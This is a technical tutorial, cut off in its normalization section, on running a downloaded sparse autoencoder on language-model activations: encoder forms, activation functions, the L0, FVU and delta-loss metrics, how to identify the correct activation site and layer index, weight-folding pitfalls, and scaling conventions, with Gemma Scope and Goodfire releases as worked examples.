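# Running a provider's sparse autoencoder on returned activations

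## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what the provider must supply

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers use to read the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers the model computes at one point in a text and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions match something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a construct in a programming language. Training an SAE for a big model is expensive, so most users download one from whoever trained it. Some also have another party run the language model and return its internal state, then apply the downloaded SAE to it.

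Running an SAE takes only a few lines of code, but it produces output for any vector of the right length. If the activations come from the wrong layer, or someone has divided them by a constant, some directions will still come out as active, and nothing in the output will show that it is meaningless. The user therefore needs details of how the SAE was trained, many of which are not in the weights file.

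A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector at a token's position and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier layers and all later ones. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one token position and one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a given layer or the output of a component inside a layer. In Llama 3.3 70B,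 an open-weight model from Meta, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token.

Reading those numbers one at a time reveals little. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) explains that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Many concepts do seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, and there may be far more such directions than numbers in the vector. An SAE is designed to find these directions on the assumption that only a few are present at any one token.

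### The encoder and the decoder

For an activation x with n numbers, Lieberum and colleagues define the two halves of an SAE as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent, which is a unit of the SAE with its own direction and value. To encode an activation x, the user takes the dot product of x with each row and adds that latent's bias from b_enc. The user then applies the function σ to these sums, called pre-activations, which sets nearly all of them to zero. The result is f(x), a list of M numbers. M is much larger than n, ranging from 16,384 in the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs to about a million in the widest.

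The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ from the latents. It multiplies each nonzero latent value by that latent's column of W_dec, sums the results and adds b_dec. In a good SAE, x̂ is close to x. The complete set of parameters is called the dictionary.

Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for every active latent. They also held each column of W_dec at length one during training. This fixes the scale of the latent values, which would otherwise be arbitrary because doubling a latent's value while halving its column leaves x̂ unchanged. With columns of length one, a latent value of 5 means a contribution of length 5 to the reconstruction, so the values of different latents can be compared.

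An older form of the encoder, easily confused with the newer one, subtracts the decoder bias from the activation first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give it as f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc). Multiplied out, the expression inside the ReLU is W_enc x plus a constant, b_enc − W_enc b_dec, so the newer form can express everything the older one can, but the stored parameters differ. Someone who downloads a dictionary in the older form and skips the subtraction shifts each latent's pre-activation by a fixed amount that varies between latents, and some latents will then be active on nearly every token or on none. The Gemma Scope team trained with the subtraction and afterwards folded the constant into b_enc, so subtracting b_dec when using those files would apply the shift twice.

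### ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The function σ determines which latents count as active, and four versions are in common use. ReLU, the oldest, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values at each token. BatchTopK keeps the B × K largest values across a batch of B tokens, so one token may have many active latents and another none. JumpReLU keeps values above a positive threshold θ, learned separately for each latent, and sets the rest to zero.

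A toy case with four latents and two tokens shows the difference. The pre-activations are (0.3, 1.2, 2.5, −0.4) at token A and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, −0.7) at token B.

| Function | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, K = 1 | 0, 0, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, K = 1, both tokens in one batch | 0, 1.2, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every θ = 1 | 0, 1.2, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

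The last two rows agree, as they would with any common threshold between 0.9 and 1.2. People use BatchTopK dictionaries in roughly this way after training. Under the batch rule, the latents at one token would depend on which other tokens shared its batch, so users usually apply a fixed threshold estimated during training instead. A user therefore needs a BatchTopK dictionary's threshold as well as its K. The July 2026 release *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, for the open model Qwen3 8B, comes with the name of the rule, K = 50 and the software class that loads it. The configuration file of Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* has three entries: an input size of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4 and k = 128. A user can work out from these that the dictionary has 28,672 latents, but not whether the 128 applies to each token or to an average over a batch.

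The encoder of a gated SAE has one path that decides whether a latent is active and another that sets its size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that when the two paths share their weights, as in their design, the encoder reduces to a JumpReLU, so this design is not a fifth kind.

### L0, FVU and delta loss

Three figures describe how well a dictionary does its job, and they come back in every later test. L0 is the number of active latents at a token, averaged over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation x̄:

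FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than a constant. Delta loss measures how much the reconstruction worsens the model's next-token predictions. The tester runs the model on a text, replaces the activation with x̂ at the SAE's place in the network, runs the remaining layers, and records the increase in cross-entropy, the model's usual training loss.

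The entry *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring SAEs, gives real values for a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. L0 is 80.47, so about half a percent of the 16,384 latents are active at a typical token. Explained variance is 0.75, so the SAE misses about a quarter of the variance (an FVU of about 0.25). The model's loss rises only slightly with the SAE, from 2.94 to 3.05, a delta loss of 0.11.

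Neuronpedia also gives a "loss score" of 0.99, but this kind of score can make a poor SAE look good. It is a form of loss recovered, which compares the loss the SAE adds with the loss added by removing the activation altogether. Removing the activation here gives a loss of 12.44, about what uniform guessing over Gemma 2's vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens would give. The score is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99. A much worse SAE, one that raised the loss by a full unit, would still score 0.89. Delta loss is less prone to this problem, and Lieberum and colleagues use it as their primary measure.

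A user who only receives activations can compute L0 and FVU from them, but not delta loss, which requires putting x̂ back into the running model. Few providers that return activations also let users insert them.

### Who supplies activations or latents

In one arrangement, the provider returns activations and the user encodes them locally. This is appealing mostly because the user needs much less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 GB of memory for its weights alone, while an SAE for one of its layers is a 4.3 GB file that an ordinary computer can hold. The user can also try several dictionaries on the same activations and inspect the reconstruction error directly. However, the user is then responsible for every detail of the encoding.

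In the other arrangement, a service runs both the model and the SAE and returns latents, often with a short text label for each. The interpretability company Goodfire (2024) opened such a service for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, through its Ember API. Neuronpedia later added hosted inference on the same model with Goodfire's SAE. Callers specify the model "llama3.3-70b-it" and the source "50-resid-post-gf". The service determines the layer, the scaling and how special tokens are treated. Unless it also returns the activations or the reconstruction error, the caller cannot directly check that these choices are correct.

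Both services run an open-weight model. As of December 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to offer outsiders activations or SAE latents through an API, though a private agreement could exist without leaving a public trace. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose developer provides its internal states, and they judged closed models insufficient for any research into internal mechanisms. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the APIs of most widely deployed models expose at most the log-probabilities of output tokens, and therefore asked when measurements on an open model can support claims about a closed one.

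The closed developers give outsiders a different kind of access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) includes a table of deeper access for researchers. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table lists the downloadable weights of gpt-oss and Gemma 3, which are below the companies' frontier models. For Anthropic, it lists one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had employee-level access in 2024. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given similar access to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

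OpenAI's pilot of November 2026 is the closest outsiders have come to reading the activations of a closed frontier model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including Goodfire, that will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals with the company's own platform, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. The assessors as a group can receive model checkpoints, from which anyone with enough hardware can compute activations. But the pilot is contract work inside one company, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that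 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Developers read the activations of their own closed models but release tools for open ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a method that turns activations into sentences to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its deployment. They released trained versions for popular open models. For now, a researcher who encodes returned activations is almost certainly working with an open-weight model that someone else serves. This is an advantage, because anyone with enough hardware can run the same model and compare the activations.

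### What has to come with a dictionary

An SAE is trained on one activation tensor in one revision of a model, so the user needs to know the exact revision and which tensor it was, called the activation site. A layer number such as "layer 12" is not enough, because a layer contains several tensors of the same size.

The provider must also state whether the encoder subtracts the decoder bias, which σ it uses, and any thresholds or K that σ requires. Many trainers divide activations by a constant before training, so the user needs either that constant or an assurance that the parameters already absorb it. The provider must also give the data types of the stored parameters and of the activations during training, because rounding can push a value across a threshold.

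The provider must also supply the tokenizer and prompt format, because different tokenizers split the same sentence at different places and chat models wrap each message in special tokens. A description of the training data is needed to show what kind of text the SAE can handle. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and they suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. The provider must also list any tokens excluded from training, since trainers often leave out special tokens and the SAE's output on those tokens means little.

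The last item, and in practice the most useful, is a set of reference outputs: a short text with its token numbers, its activations at the site, and the latent values the trainer's own code computes from them. A user who reproduces these confirms most of the other items at once, including any the trainer forgot to write down.

### Two releases against the list

Few releases supply all of this. The table compares the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with the one Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The second column comes from Neuronpedia's record and the Gemma Scope paper, and the third comes mainly from the model card of Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*.

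| Item | Gemma Scope, layer 12 | Goodfire, layer 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | Model name only | Model name only |
| Activation site | blocks.12.hook_resid_post | "Layer 50"; Neuronpedia adds "Resid Post" |
| Encoder form and biases | Equations in the paper | No entry on the card |
| Normalization | None needed, according to Lieberum and colleagues | No entry on the card |
| Thresholds or K | One learned threshold per latent; Neuronpedia has "relu" | Average L0 of 121, no rule |
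| Data type | float32 | No entry on the card; 32-bit from the file |
| Tokenizer and prompt format | Plain documents, context of 1,024 tokens | No entry on the card |
| Training data | Gemma 1's pretraining mix; Neuronpedia has the Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chat conversations |
| Excluded tokens | Start, end and padding tokens | No entry on the card |
| Reference outputs | Averages such as L0 and loss | Average L0 |

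The Gemma Scope column looks nearly complete, but only because it draws on two sources, which disagree in two places. Neuronpedia's record lists the dataset as "monology/pile-uncopyrighted", a version of the public text collection called the Pile. Lieberum and colleagues trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and they note that the Pile is a different dataset. Neuronpedia's entry probably describes the text that someone used to test the SAE, because the same dataset name appears among the evaluation settings further down the record. A user who assumed the entry named the training data would misjudge which texts resemble the SAE's training data.

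The other disagreement, which can do more damage, is that Neuronpedia lists the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". These could both be right, since a JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold added. But a user who builds the encoder from the second entry alone will keep every value between zero and the threshold, which a correct encoder discards. The user could notice the error because L0 would be well above 80.

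Google's later releases are tidier but still contain errors. *Gemma Scope 2*, for the Gemma 3 models, includes a configuration file alongside each SAE's parameters. However, the card for the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model describes one folder as trained on "gemma-v3-270m-pt", a base model less than a tenth of that size. Presumably someone copied the sentence from another card.

The problem with Goodfire's release is missing information rather than contradictory information. In July 2026 the configuration panel of Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* showed the name of a .pt file, the standard format for saving PyTorch models, and the words "No Configuration Found". That notice refers to Neuronpedia's records. Goodfire's repository does include a 480-byte config.yaml, and the card links a notebook with usage code, so a user should open both before guessing at anything.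 According to the card, Goodfire removed "toxic features" before the release. The L0 of 121 is an average, so a user should not enter it as K.

### What the bare file still gives away

Even without documentation, the size of the .pt file helps narrow down the number of latents. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists the file at 4.3 GB. An SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B needs an encoder row and a decoder column of 8,192 numbers each for every latent. With 65,536 latents, the two matrices would hold 2 × 8,192 × 65,536 = 1,073,741,824 numbers. At 4 bytes each, they would take up 4,294,967,296 bytes, or 4.3 GB.

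The match is good evidence for 65,536 latents at 4 bytes per number, but 131,072 latents at 2 bytes per number would fill the same space. The file listing on the repository page includes "torch.FloatStorage", PyTorch's container for 32-bit floats, so each number takes 4 bytes. At 4 bytes per number, a file that rounds to 4.3 GB can hold roughly 64,900 to 66,400 latents. Neuronpedia has a page for latent number 65,216, so there are at least that many, and 65,536 is the only multiple of 8,192 in the range. A multiple is reasonable to expect because Goodfire set the width of its earlier SAE for Llama 3 8B through an expansion factor, a multiplier on the size of the residual stream.

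The file size can't show whether the dictionary uses ReLU or JumpReLU, because a vector of 65,536 thresholds would add only about a quarter of a megabyte, too little to change the rounded size. Loading the file and printing the names and shapes of its tensors would show whether a threshold vector exists, but not whether to subtract the decoder bias from the activations before encoding them. For the Llama 3 8B SAE, Goodfire published equations with a plain ReLU and no subtraction, and the same form is a reasonable first guess here.

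Scaling is the hardest item to recover, because a constant that the trainer applied outside the SAE isn't stored in any of the released tensors. The only hint is in the release announcement, where Goodfire names Anthropic's April update as the starting point for its parameterisation. According to Lieberum and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers scaled their activations in that update to an average length equal to the square root of the number of entries in the vector, which is about 90.5 for 8,192 entries. A user has to find out from the notebook or by experiment whether Goodfire kept that step and whether it folded the constant into the weights before release.

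## Finding the activation site the dictionary was trained on

"Layer 12" is an ambiguous name for an activation site. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and a single layer involves nine vectors of that length per token, counting its input and output.

### The tensors in one block

A transformer layer, or block, has two parts, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector on its own. Gemma 2 has an RMSNorm at the start and end of each part. An RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

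Block 12 starts with the residual stream as block 11 left it. An RMSNorm rescales a copy, and eight attention heads each compute 256 numbers from that copy and from the earlier tokens. The block concatenates the head outputs into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which a matrix called W_O maps to 2,304 numbers. A second RMSNorm rescales the result, and the block adds it to the stream. The MLP half follows the same pattern: RMSNorm, MLP, RMSNorm, addition. The final sum is the input to block 13.

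For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three of these places: the joined head outputs before W_O, the MLP output after its RMSNorm, and the residual stream at the end of the block. Google kept all three for Gemma Scope 2. Both releases number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the first block after the embedding step, which turns tokens into vectors, and layer 12 is the thirteenth block.

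In Gemma 2 2B, a user can recognise activations from the attention site by their length of 2,048. This check fails for Llama 3.3 70B because its 64 heads of 128 numbers each give a length of 8,192, the same as its residual stream.

The two Gemma Scope releases also include transcoders, which have the same parts as an SAE but a different job. A transcoder takes the MLP's input, just after the RMSNorm, and approximates the MLP's output. Its encoder and decoder have the same shapes as those of a residual-stream SAE, so someone can easily load one as the other. Google's skip transcoders have one extra matrix, which maps the input straight to the output:

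ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

An unexpected square matrix in a file is therefore a hint that the dictionary isn't an SAE.

Normalization is placed slightly differently in other model families. Llama models don't apply RMSNorm to the outputs of attention or the MLP, so the distinction between pre- and post-normalization outputs doesn't apply to them. OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs of attention and the MLP but not their inputs.

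### Names for the same tensor

TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations, attaches a named hook to each point of interest. A hook is a function that runs whenever the model computes a given tensor. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most people use to run open models, names modules instead, and a user can hook a module's input or output. It can also return a list called hidden_states, which Hugging Face's *Model outputs* defines as the output of the embedding followed by the output of each layer.

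The table translates between these schemes for layer 12 of Gemma 2. The version 3 names come mostly from TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, and the module names from Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code. Every TransformerLens name needs the prefix "blocks.12.".

| Tensor | TransformerLens, older name | TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face module | hidden_states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | hook_resid_pre | hook_in | input of layers.12 | entry 12 |
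| Joined head outputs before W_O (Gemma Scope attention site) | attn.hook_z | attn.o.hook_in | input of self_attn.o_proj | none |
| Attention output after W_O, before RMSNorm | no separate name | attn.hook_out | output of self_attn | none |
| Attention output after RMSNorm | hook_attn_out | not in the general list | output of post_attention_layernorm | none |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | hook_resid_mid | ln2.hook_in | input of pre_feedforward_layernorm | none |
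| MLP input after RMSNorm, without gains (Gemma Scope transcoder input) | ln2.hook_normalized, after folding | ln2.hook_out, after folding | output of pre_feedforward_layernorm, divided by the gains | none |
| MLP output before RMSNorm | no separate name | mlp.hook_out | output of mlp | none |
| MLP output after RMSNorm (Gemma Scope MLP site) | hook_mlp_out | not in the general list | output of post_feedforward_layernorm | none |
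| Residual stream after the block (Gemma Scope residual site) | hook_resid_post | hook_out | output of layers.12 | entry 13 |

Some TransformerLens hook names are ambiguous. Its documentation lists attn.hook_out as the new name for both hook_attn_out and hook_resid_mid, but the first is what attention adds to the residual stream and the second is the stream after that addition. The input of the second norm, ln2.hook_in, is a safer way to get hook_resid_mid. The same list equates hook_mlp_out with the output of the MLP module. That works for Llama, but in Gemma 2 the module ends before the RMSNorm that follows the MLP, while the older hook_mlp_out comes after it. For Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries, hooking post_feedforward_layernorm avoids the ambiguity.

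Hugging Face's module names can also be misleading. In its Gemma 2 code, `post_attention_layernorm` rescales the attention output before it is added to the residual stream, while the module with that name in its Llama code rescales the residual stream before the MLP. A hook written for one family will run on the other but return a different kind of tensor.

Many dictionaries come with the name of the activation site they were trained on. SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, stores a TransformerLens name as hook_name and, for some dictionaries, a Hugging Face name as hf_hook_name. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows how to extract the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B through TransformerLens, through a Hugging Face hook on layer 12, and through NNsight, another library for reading activations. The NNsight example takes element 0 of the layer's output, which is correct if the layer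 returns a tuple with the hidden states first. If the layer returns a plain tensor, element 0 contains only the activations for the first prompt in the batch. The guide's Hugging Face example checks whether the output is a tuple or a tensor, and that check is worth copying.

### Off-by-one errors

Because entry 0 of hidden_states is the embedding, the output of layer L is entry L + 1. Someone who asks a provider for entry 12 receives the output of layer 11. A dictionary trained on the stream before a block needs the entry with the same number as the block, so one trained at blocks.8.hook_resid_pre needs entry 8. The names blocks.12.hook_resid_post and blocks.13.hook_resid_pre refer to the same tensor, entry 13.

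It is also easy to choose the wrong layer in TransformerLens. Its older model class can stop partway through the network, without running the layer it stops at, according to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. Stopping at layer 1 runs the embedding and the first block, so a user who wants the output of layer 12 has to stop at layer 13.

An off-by-one error is hard to see in the output. Lieberum and colleagues note that any single attention or MLP layer typically contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream. Entries 12 and 13 are therefore similar vectors, and an SAE trained on one will probably find many of the right latents in the other. The values will be somewhat off and some latents will be missing, but the top ten latents may still look sensible.

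*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* is a library from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, for training and loading TopK dictionaries. Its loading example shows how ordinary code can introduce the error. The example loads all the SAEs of a Llama 3 8B release, sorted by hook point, and pairs them in order with the entries of hidden_states. It assumes that the hook points are embed_tokens, layers.0, layers.1 and so on. If the release has a dictionary for the embedding and one for every layer, the 33 dictionaries match the 33 entries in the right order.

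Without an embedding dictionary, the pairing shifts by one. The SAE for layers.0 gets the embedding, the SAE for layers.1 gets the output of layer 0, and so on. Python's zip function, which does the pairing, stops at the end of the shorter list, so the leftover entry raises no error. The mismatch grows when the set skips layers. EleutherAI gives a command that trains SAEs on every even layer. The SAE for layers.30 is the sixteenth in that set, so the example would pair it with entry 15 instead of entry 31. Looking up each dictionary by name and adding one to its layer number gives the correct entry in both cases.

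A release can prevent the problem by stating its convention in terms of code. In *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, the Hugging Face user dams2005 specifies that layer L means entry L + 1 of hidden_states and that the training activations came from the output of module L. These two descriptions agree for the dictionaries at layers 7, 15 and 23, but may not for the one at layer 31.

Layer 31 is the last of the model's 32 layers, so its output should be entry 32, the last in the list. But models of this kind apply one more norm after the last block, and the last entry often comes from after that norm. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user who had counted 13 entries for GPT-2's 12 blocks asked whether the last one came from before or after the final norm. In the library's GPT-2 code, it comes from after. Hugging Face's current documentation warns only that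 some models normalize or otherwise process the last hidden state. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes newer code that collects hidden states with a hook on each block. Going by that description alone, the last entry would come from before the norm. The behaviour may depend on the model and the version, so it is better to test it.

To encode layer 31, the sample code on the OLMo 3 card takes entry 32 of the returned list. If the user's software version applies the final RMSNorm to that entry, the SAE receives activations of a kind it was not trained on. The checks that dams2005 reports would not catch this. One confirmed that the exported weights match the training checkpoint exactly, and another that 256 real activation vectors produced finite reconstructions, which vectors from the wrong site would also do. Hooking module 31 directly captures its output before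 the final norm. A user who has only the returned list can test entry 32 by dividing each token's vector, element by element, by the gains of the final RMSNorm, which are in the model's public weights. If the root mean square of the result is 1 at every token, the norm has already been applied.

A hook can be on the wrong module even when the index is right. In *GPT2*, another forum question, a user wanted the output of the twentieth block of GPT-2 medium and correctly took entry 20 of hidden_states. It didn't match the output of a hook on the last step inside that block's MLP, because the hook returned what the MLP adds to the residual stream, before the addition. Both vectors have 1,024 numbers, so checking their shapes would not have revealed the mistake.

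### Folded gains and centred weights

The activations can differ even when the site's name matches, because the library may have changed the model's weights. By default, TransformerLens' older loading function simplifies the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions but can alter its activations. SAELens' guide warns that this "may break your SAE" and recommends from_pretrained_no_processing, which skips the simplification, because most trainers use raw activations.

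One simplification, called folding, moves the gains of a norm into the weights that follow it. If r is the vector after division by its root mean square, g the gains and W the next matrix, the model normally computes (r ⊙ g)W, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying each row of W by its gain beforehand gives a new matrix W′ with rW′ = (r ⊙ g)W. For example, if r is (1, −1) and the gains are (2, 0.5), the tensor between the norm and the matrix is (2, −0.5) before folding and (1, −1) after, but the result of the multiplication is the same. Folding doesn't change the residual stream, so it matters only to dictionaries that use the output of a norm.

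Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's transcoders on the output of the RMSNorm before the MLP, after folding that norm's gains into the MLP's input matrices. A user who hooks the same place in an unmodified model gets vectors that still include the gains and needs to divide them out. Hugging Face's Gemma code stores each gain minus one, so the user must first add one to each stored value. If the residual stream between attention and the MLP is available, it's simpler to divide that vector by its own root mean square. With either method, the user can check that every resulting vector has length 48, the square root of its dimension, 2,304.

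Their paper includes loading code for TransformerLens, with comments on which simplifications are valid for Gemma 2. The gains of the final norm and of the norms before attention and the MLP can be folded into the next matrix. The gains of the norms after attention and the MLP cannot, because their output is added to the residual stream without passing through a matrix first.

Centring does change the residual stream. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it, so the mean of the residual stream never affects what later layers compute. TransformerLens removes this mean by subtracting the mean from all weights and biases that write to the stream. A residual vector of (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1). For an SAE latent whose encoder row is (1, 0, 0), the dot product falls from 4 to 2, which may put the latent below its threshold.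 Only latents whose encoder weights sum to zero are unaffected. A provider that runs the model with ordinary software will return uncentred activations. If the trainer used centred ones, the user can reproduce them by subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so centring would change the predictions of a Gemma or Llama model. TransformerLens specifies that centring should be off for such models. With it off, a residual-stream SAE for Gemma 2 should work even on a model with folded gains. SAELens' warning matters most for LayerNorm models and for sites inside a block.

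A third simplification affects attention dictionaries in models whose heads have value biases, such as GPT-2. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens. The weights sum to one, so a constant bias b_V in those vectors passes through unchanged. TransformerLens moves this bias past W_O into the layer's output bias. The joined head outputs before W_O then lack b_V, which shifts every latent of an SAE at that site by a fixed amount.

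Version 3 of TransformerLens reverses the default by keeping the raw Hugging Face weights in its new class, TransformerBridge. Its migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. Moving a script between the older class and the new one can therefore change the activations under the same hook name. The older class still works but, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, will be removed in the next major version.

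According to the migration guide, hook_resid_pre works on the new class without further steps, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* states that old names become available only after the user switches on compatibility mode. That mode also folds and centres the weights unless the user sets no_processing to true, so someone who turns it on just to use a familiar hook name may get processed activations unintentionally.

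### Searching for an undocumented site

If a release doesn't identify the site, the user can encode activations from several candidates and compare the results. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was trained on the residual stream after layer 50, and only the layer numbering is in doubt, which leaves two likely candidates. If Goodfire counted layers from zero, the tensor is entry 51 of hidden_states. If it counted from one, the tensor is entry 50, which is also the input of zero-indexed layer 50.

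The user takes a few thousand tokens, preferably from chat conversations because Goodfire trained on those, leaves out the special tokens, and encodes both entries for the same text. The right entry should have the lower FVU and an L0 near the published average of 121. Neighbouring entries are so similar that the gap may be small, so it helps to encode entries 49 and 52 as well. If FVU is lowest at 51 and rises on both sides, 51 is probably the right entry. If FVU is still falling at 49 or 52, the search should continue in that direction.

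Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is better than raw squared error for comparing candidate sites, because squared error depends on the norm of the vectors. An MLP output usually has a much smaller norm than the residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction of it can have a small squared error. An unknown scaling constant can still distort the comparison, because the right tensor at the wrong scale may have a higher FVU than a tensor from a neighbouring site. Each candidate therefore needs to be tested with each plausible constant.

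L0 is a useful check for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, where the wrong tensor can activate far too many latents or almost none. The OLMo 3 SAE for layer 31 is a TopK dictionary, so it has 128 active latents whether or not the activations are right, and the only check left is the reconstruction error. dams2005 gives a final normalized error of about 0.33 for that dictionary, and a much larger value on similar text would suggest a wrong site.

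Candidates inside a block take more work, because hidden_states doesn't include them. The difference between two consecutive entries gives only the sum of what attention and the MLP added. But a user who has entry 50 for every token of a text can run the next block locally and record every tensor inside it. A block of Llama 3.3 70B has about 856 million parameters, or 1.7 GB at two bytes each, compared with 140 GB for the whole model. The local output should closely match entry 51, and a match confirms that the user has put the block together correctly.

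If no candidate gives a reasonable error, the dictionary may be a transcoder. The user can test this by encoding the MLP's input, with and without gains, and comparing the decoder's output with the MLP's output instead of with the input.

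## Applying the normalization constants

An SAE can receive the right tensor at the wrong scale. Some trainers build their normalization constant into the published parameters, while others leave the division to the user, so a user can mistakenly divide twice or not at all.

### Why trainers rescale activations

Training an SAE minimizes the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. Suppose the activations of one layer are ten times as long as those of another. An equally good reconstruction then has 100 times the squared error but the same number of active latents, so λ must be 100 times as large to keep the same balance. Lieberum and colleagues report that the norms (lengths) of raw activations can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Rescaling the activations let them use the same settings more reliably across more than 400 SAEs.

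*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, an early LessWrong post, reports that without normalization, training on several layers at once gave an L0 of around 100 in some layers and a very different L0 in others.

### The conventions in use

Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from a site by one constant C, chosen so that the average squared norm became 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also uses a single constant, but it makes the average norm √n, where n is the number of entries in the vector. This second scaling was meant to make a given λ mean the same thing in transformers of different sizes.

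The two rules give very different constants. Suppose half the activations at a site in Gemma 2 2B have norm 100 and half have norm 300. The average squared norm is 50,000, so the Gemma Scope rule divides activations by √50,000, about 224. The average norm is 200 and √2,304 is 48, so Anthropic's rule divides them by 200/48, about 4.2. Activations scaled by Anthropic's rule are therefore about 54 times as long as those scaled by the Gemma Scope rule, and biases or thresholds trained under one rule do not work under the other.

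This is the April update that Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* names as the starting point. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a revised setup that, among other things, learns the logarithm of each threshold.

Per-token normalization divides each activation by a number computed from that activation. In one common form, borrowed from LayerNorm, the user subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Two activations that point in the same direction but differ in norm then produce identical latents. In z-scoring, the trainer instead subtracts each coordinate's mean over the training set and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation. This changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

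SAELens records the choice in a setting named normalize_activations. The table matches its options to these conventions. The last column shows whether a trainer can build the normalization into the parameters, so that users can encode raw activations.

| Convention | Step before encoding | SAELens option | Can the parameters absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | None | "none" | Nothing to absorb |
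| One constant, average squared norm 1 | Divide by C | No option of its own | Yes |
| One constant, average norm √n | Multiply by √n / average norm | "expected_average_only_in" | Yes |
| Per token, norm √n | Multiply by √n / the vector's own norm | "constant_norm_rescale" | No |
| Per token, centred | Subtract the mean of the entries, divide by their standard deviation | "layer_norm" | No |
| Z-scoring | Subtract each coordinate's mean, divide by its standard deviation | No option | Yes, but the decoder columns change length |

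The option "expected_average_only_in" is common. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends it for matching Anthropic's setup, and in July 2025 SAELens called it a good idea for all SAEs. Other libraries use different names; OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* lists "token-wise", "batch-wise", "dataset-wise" and "inference". The "inference" option is presumably for parameters that already contain the constant.

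### Absorbing the constant into the parameters

During training, a Gemma Scope SAE divides the raw activation by C, subtracts the decoder bias, encodes, decodes, and multiplies the result by C:

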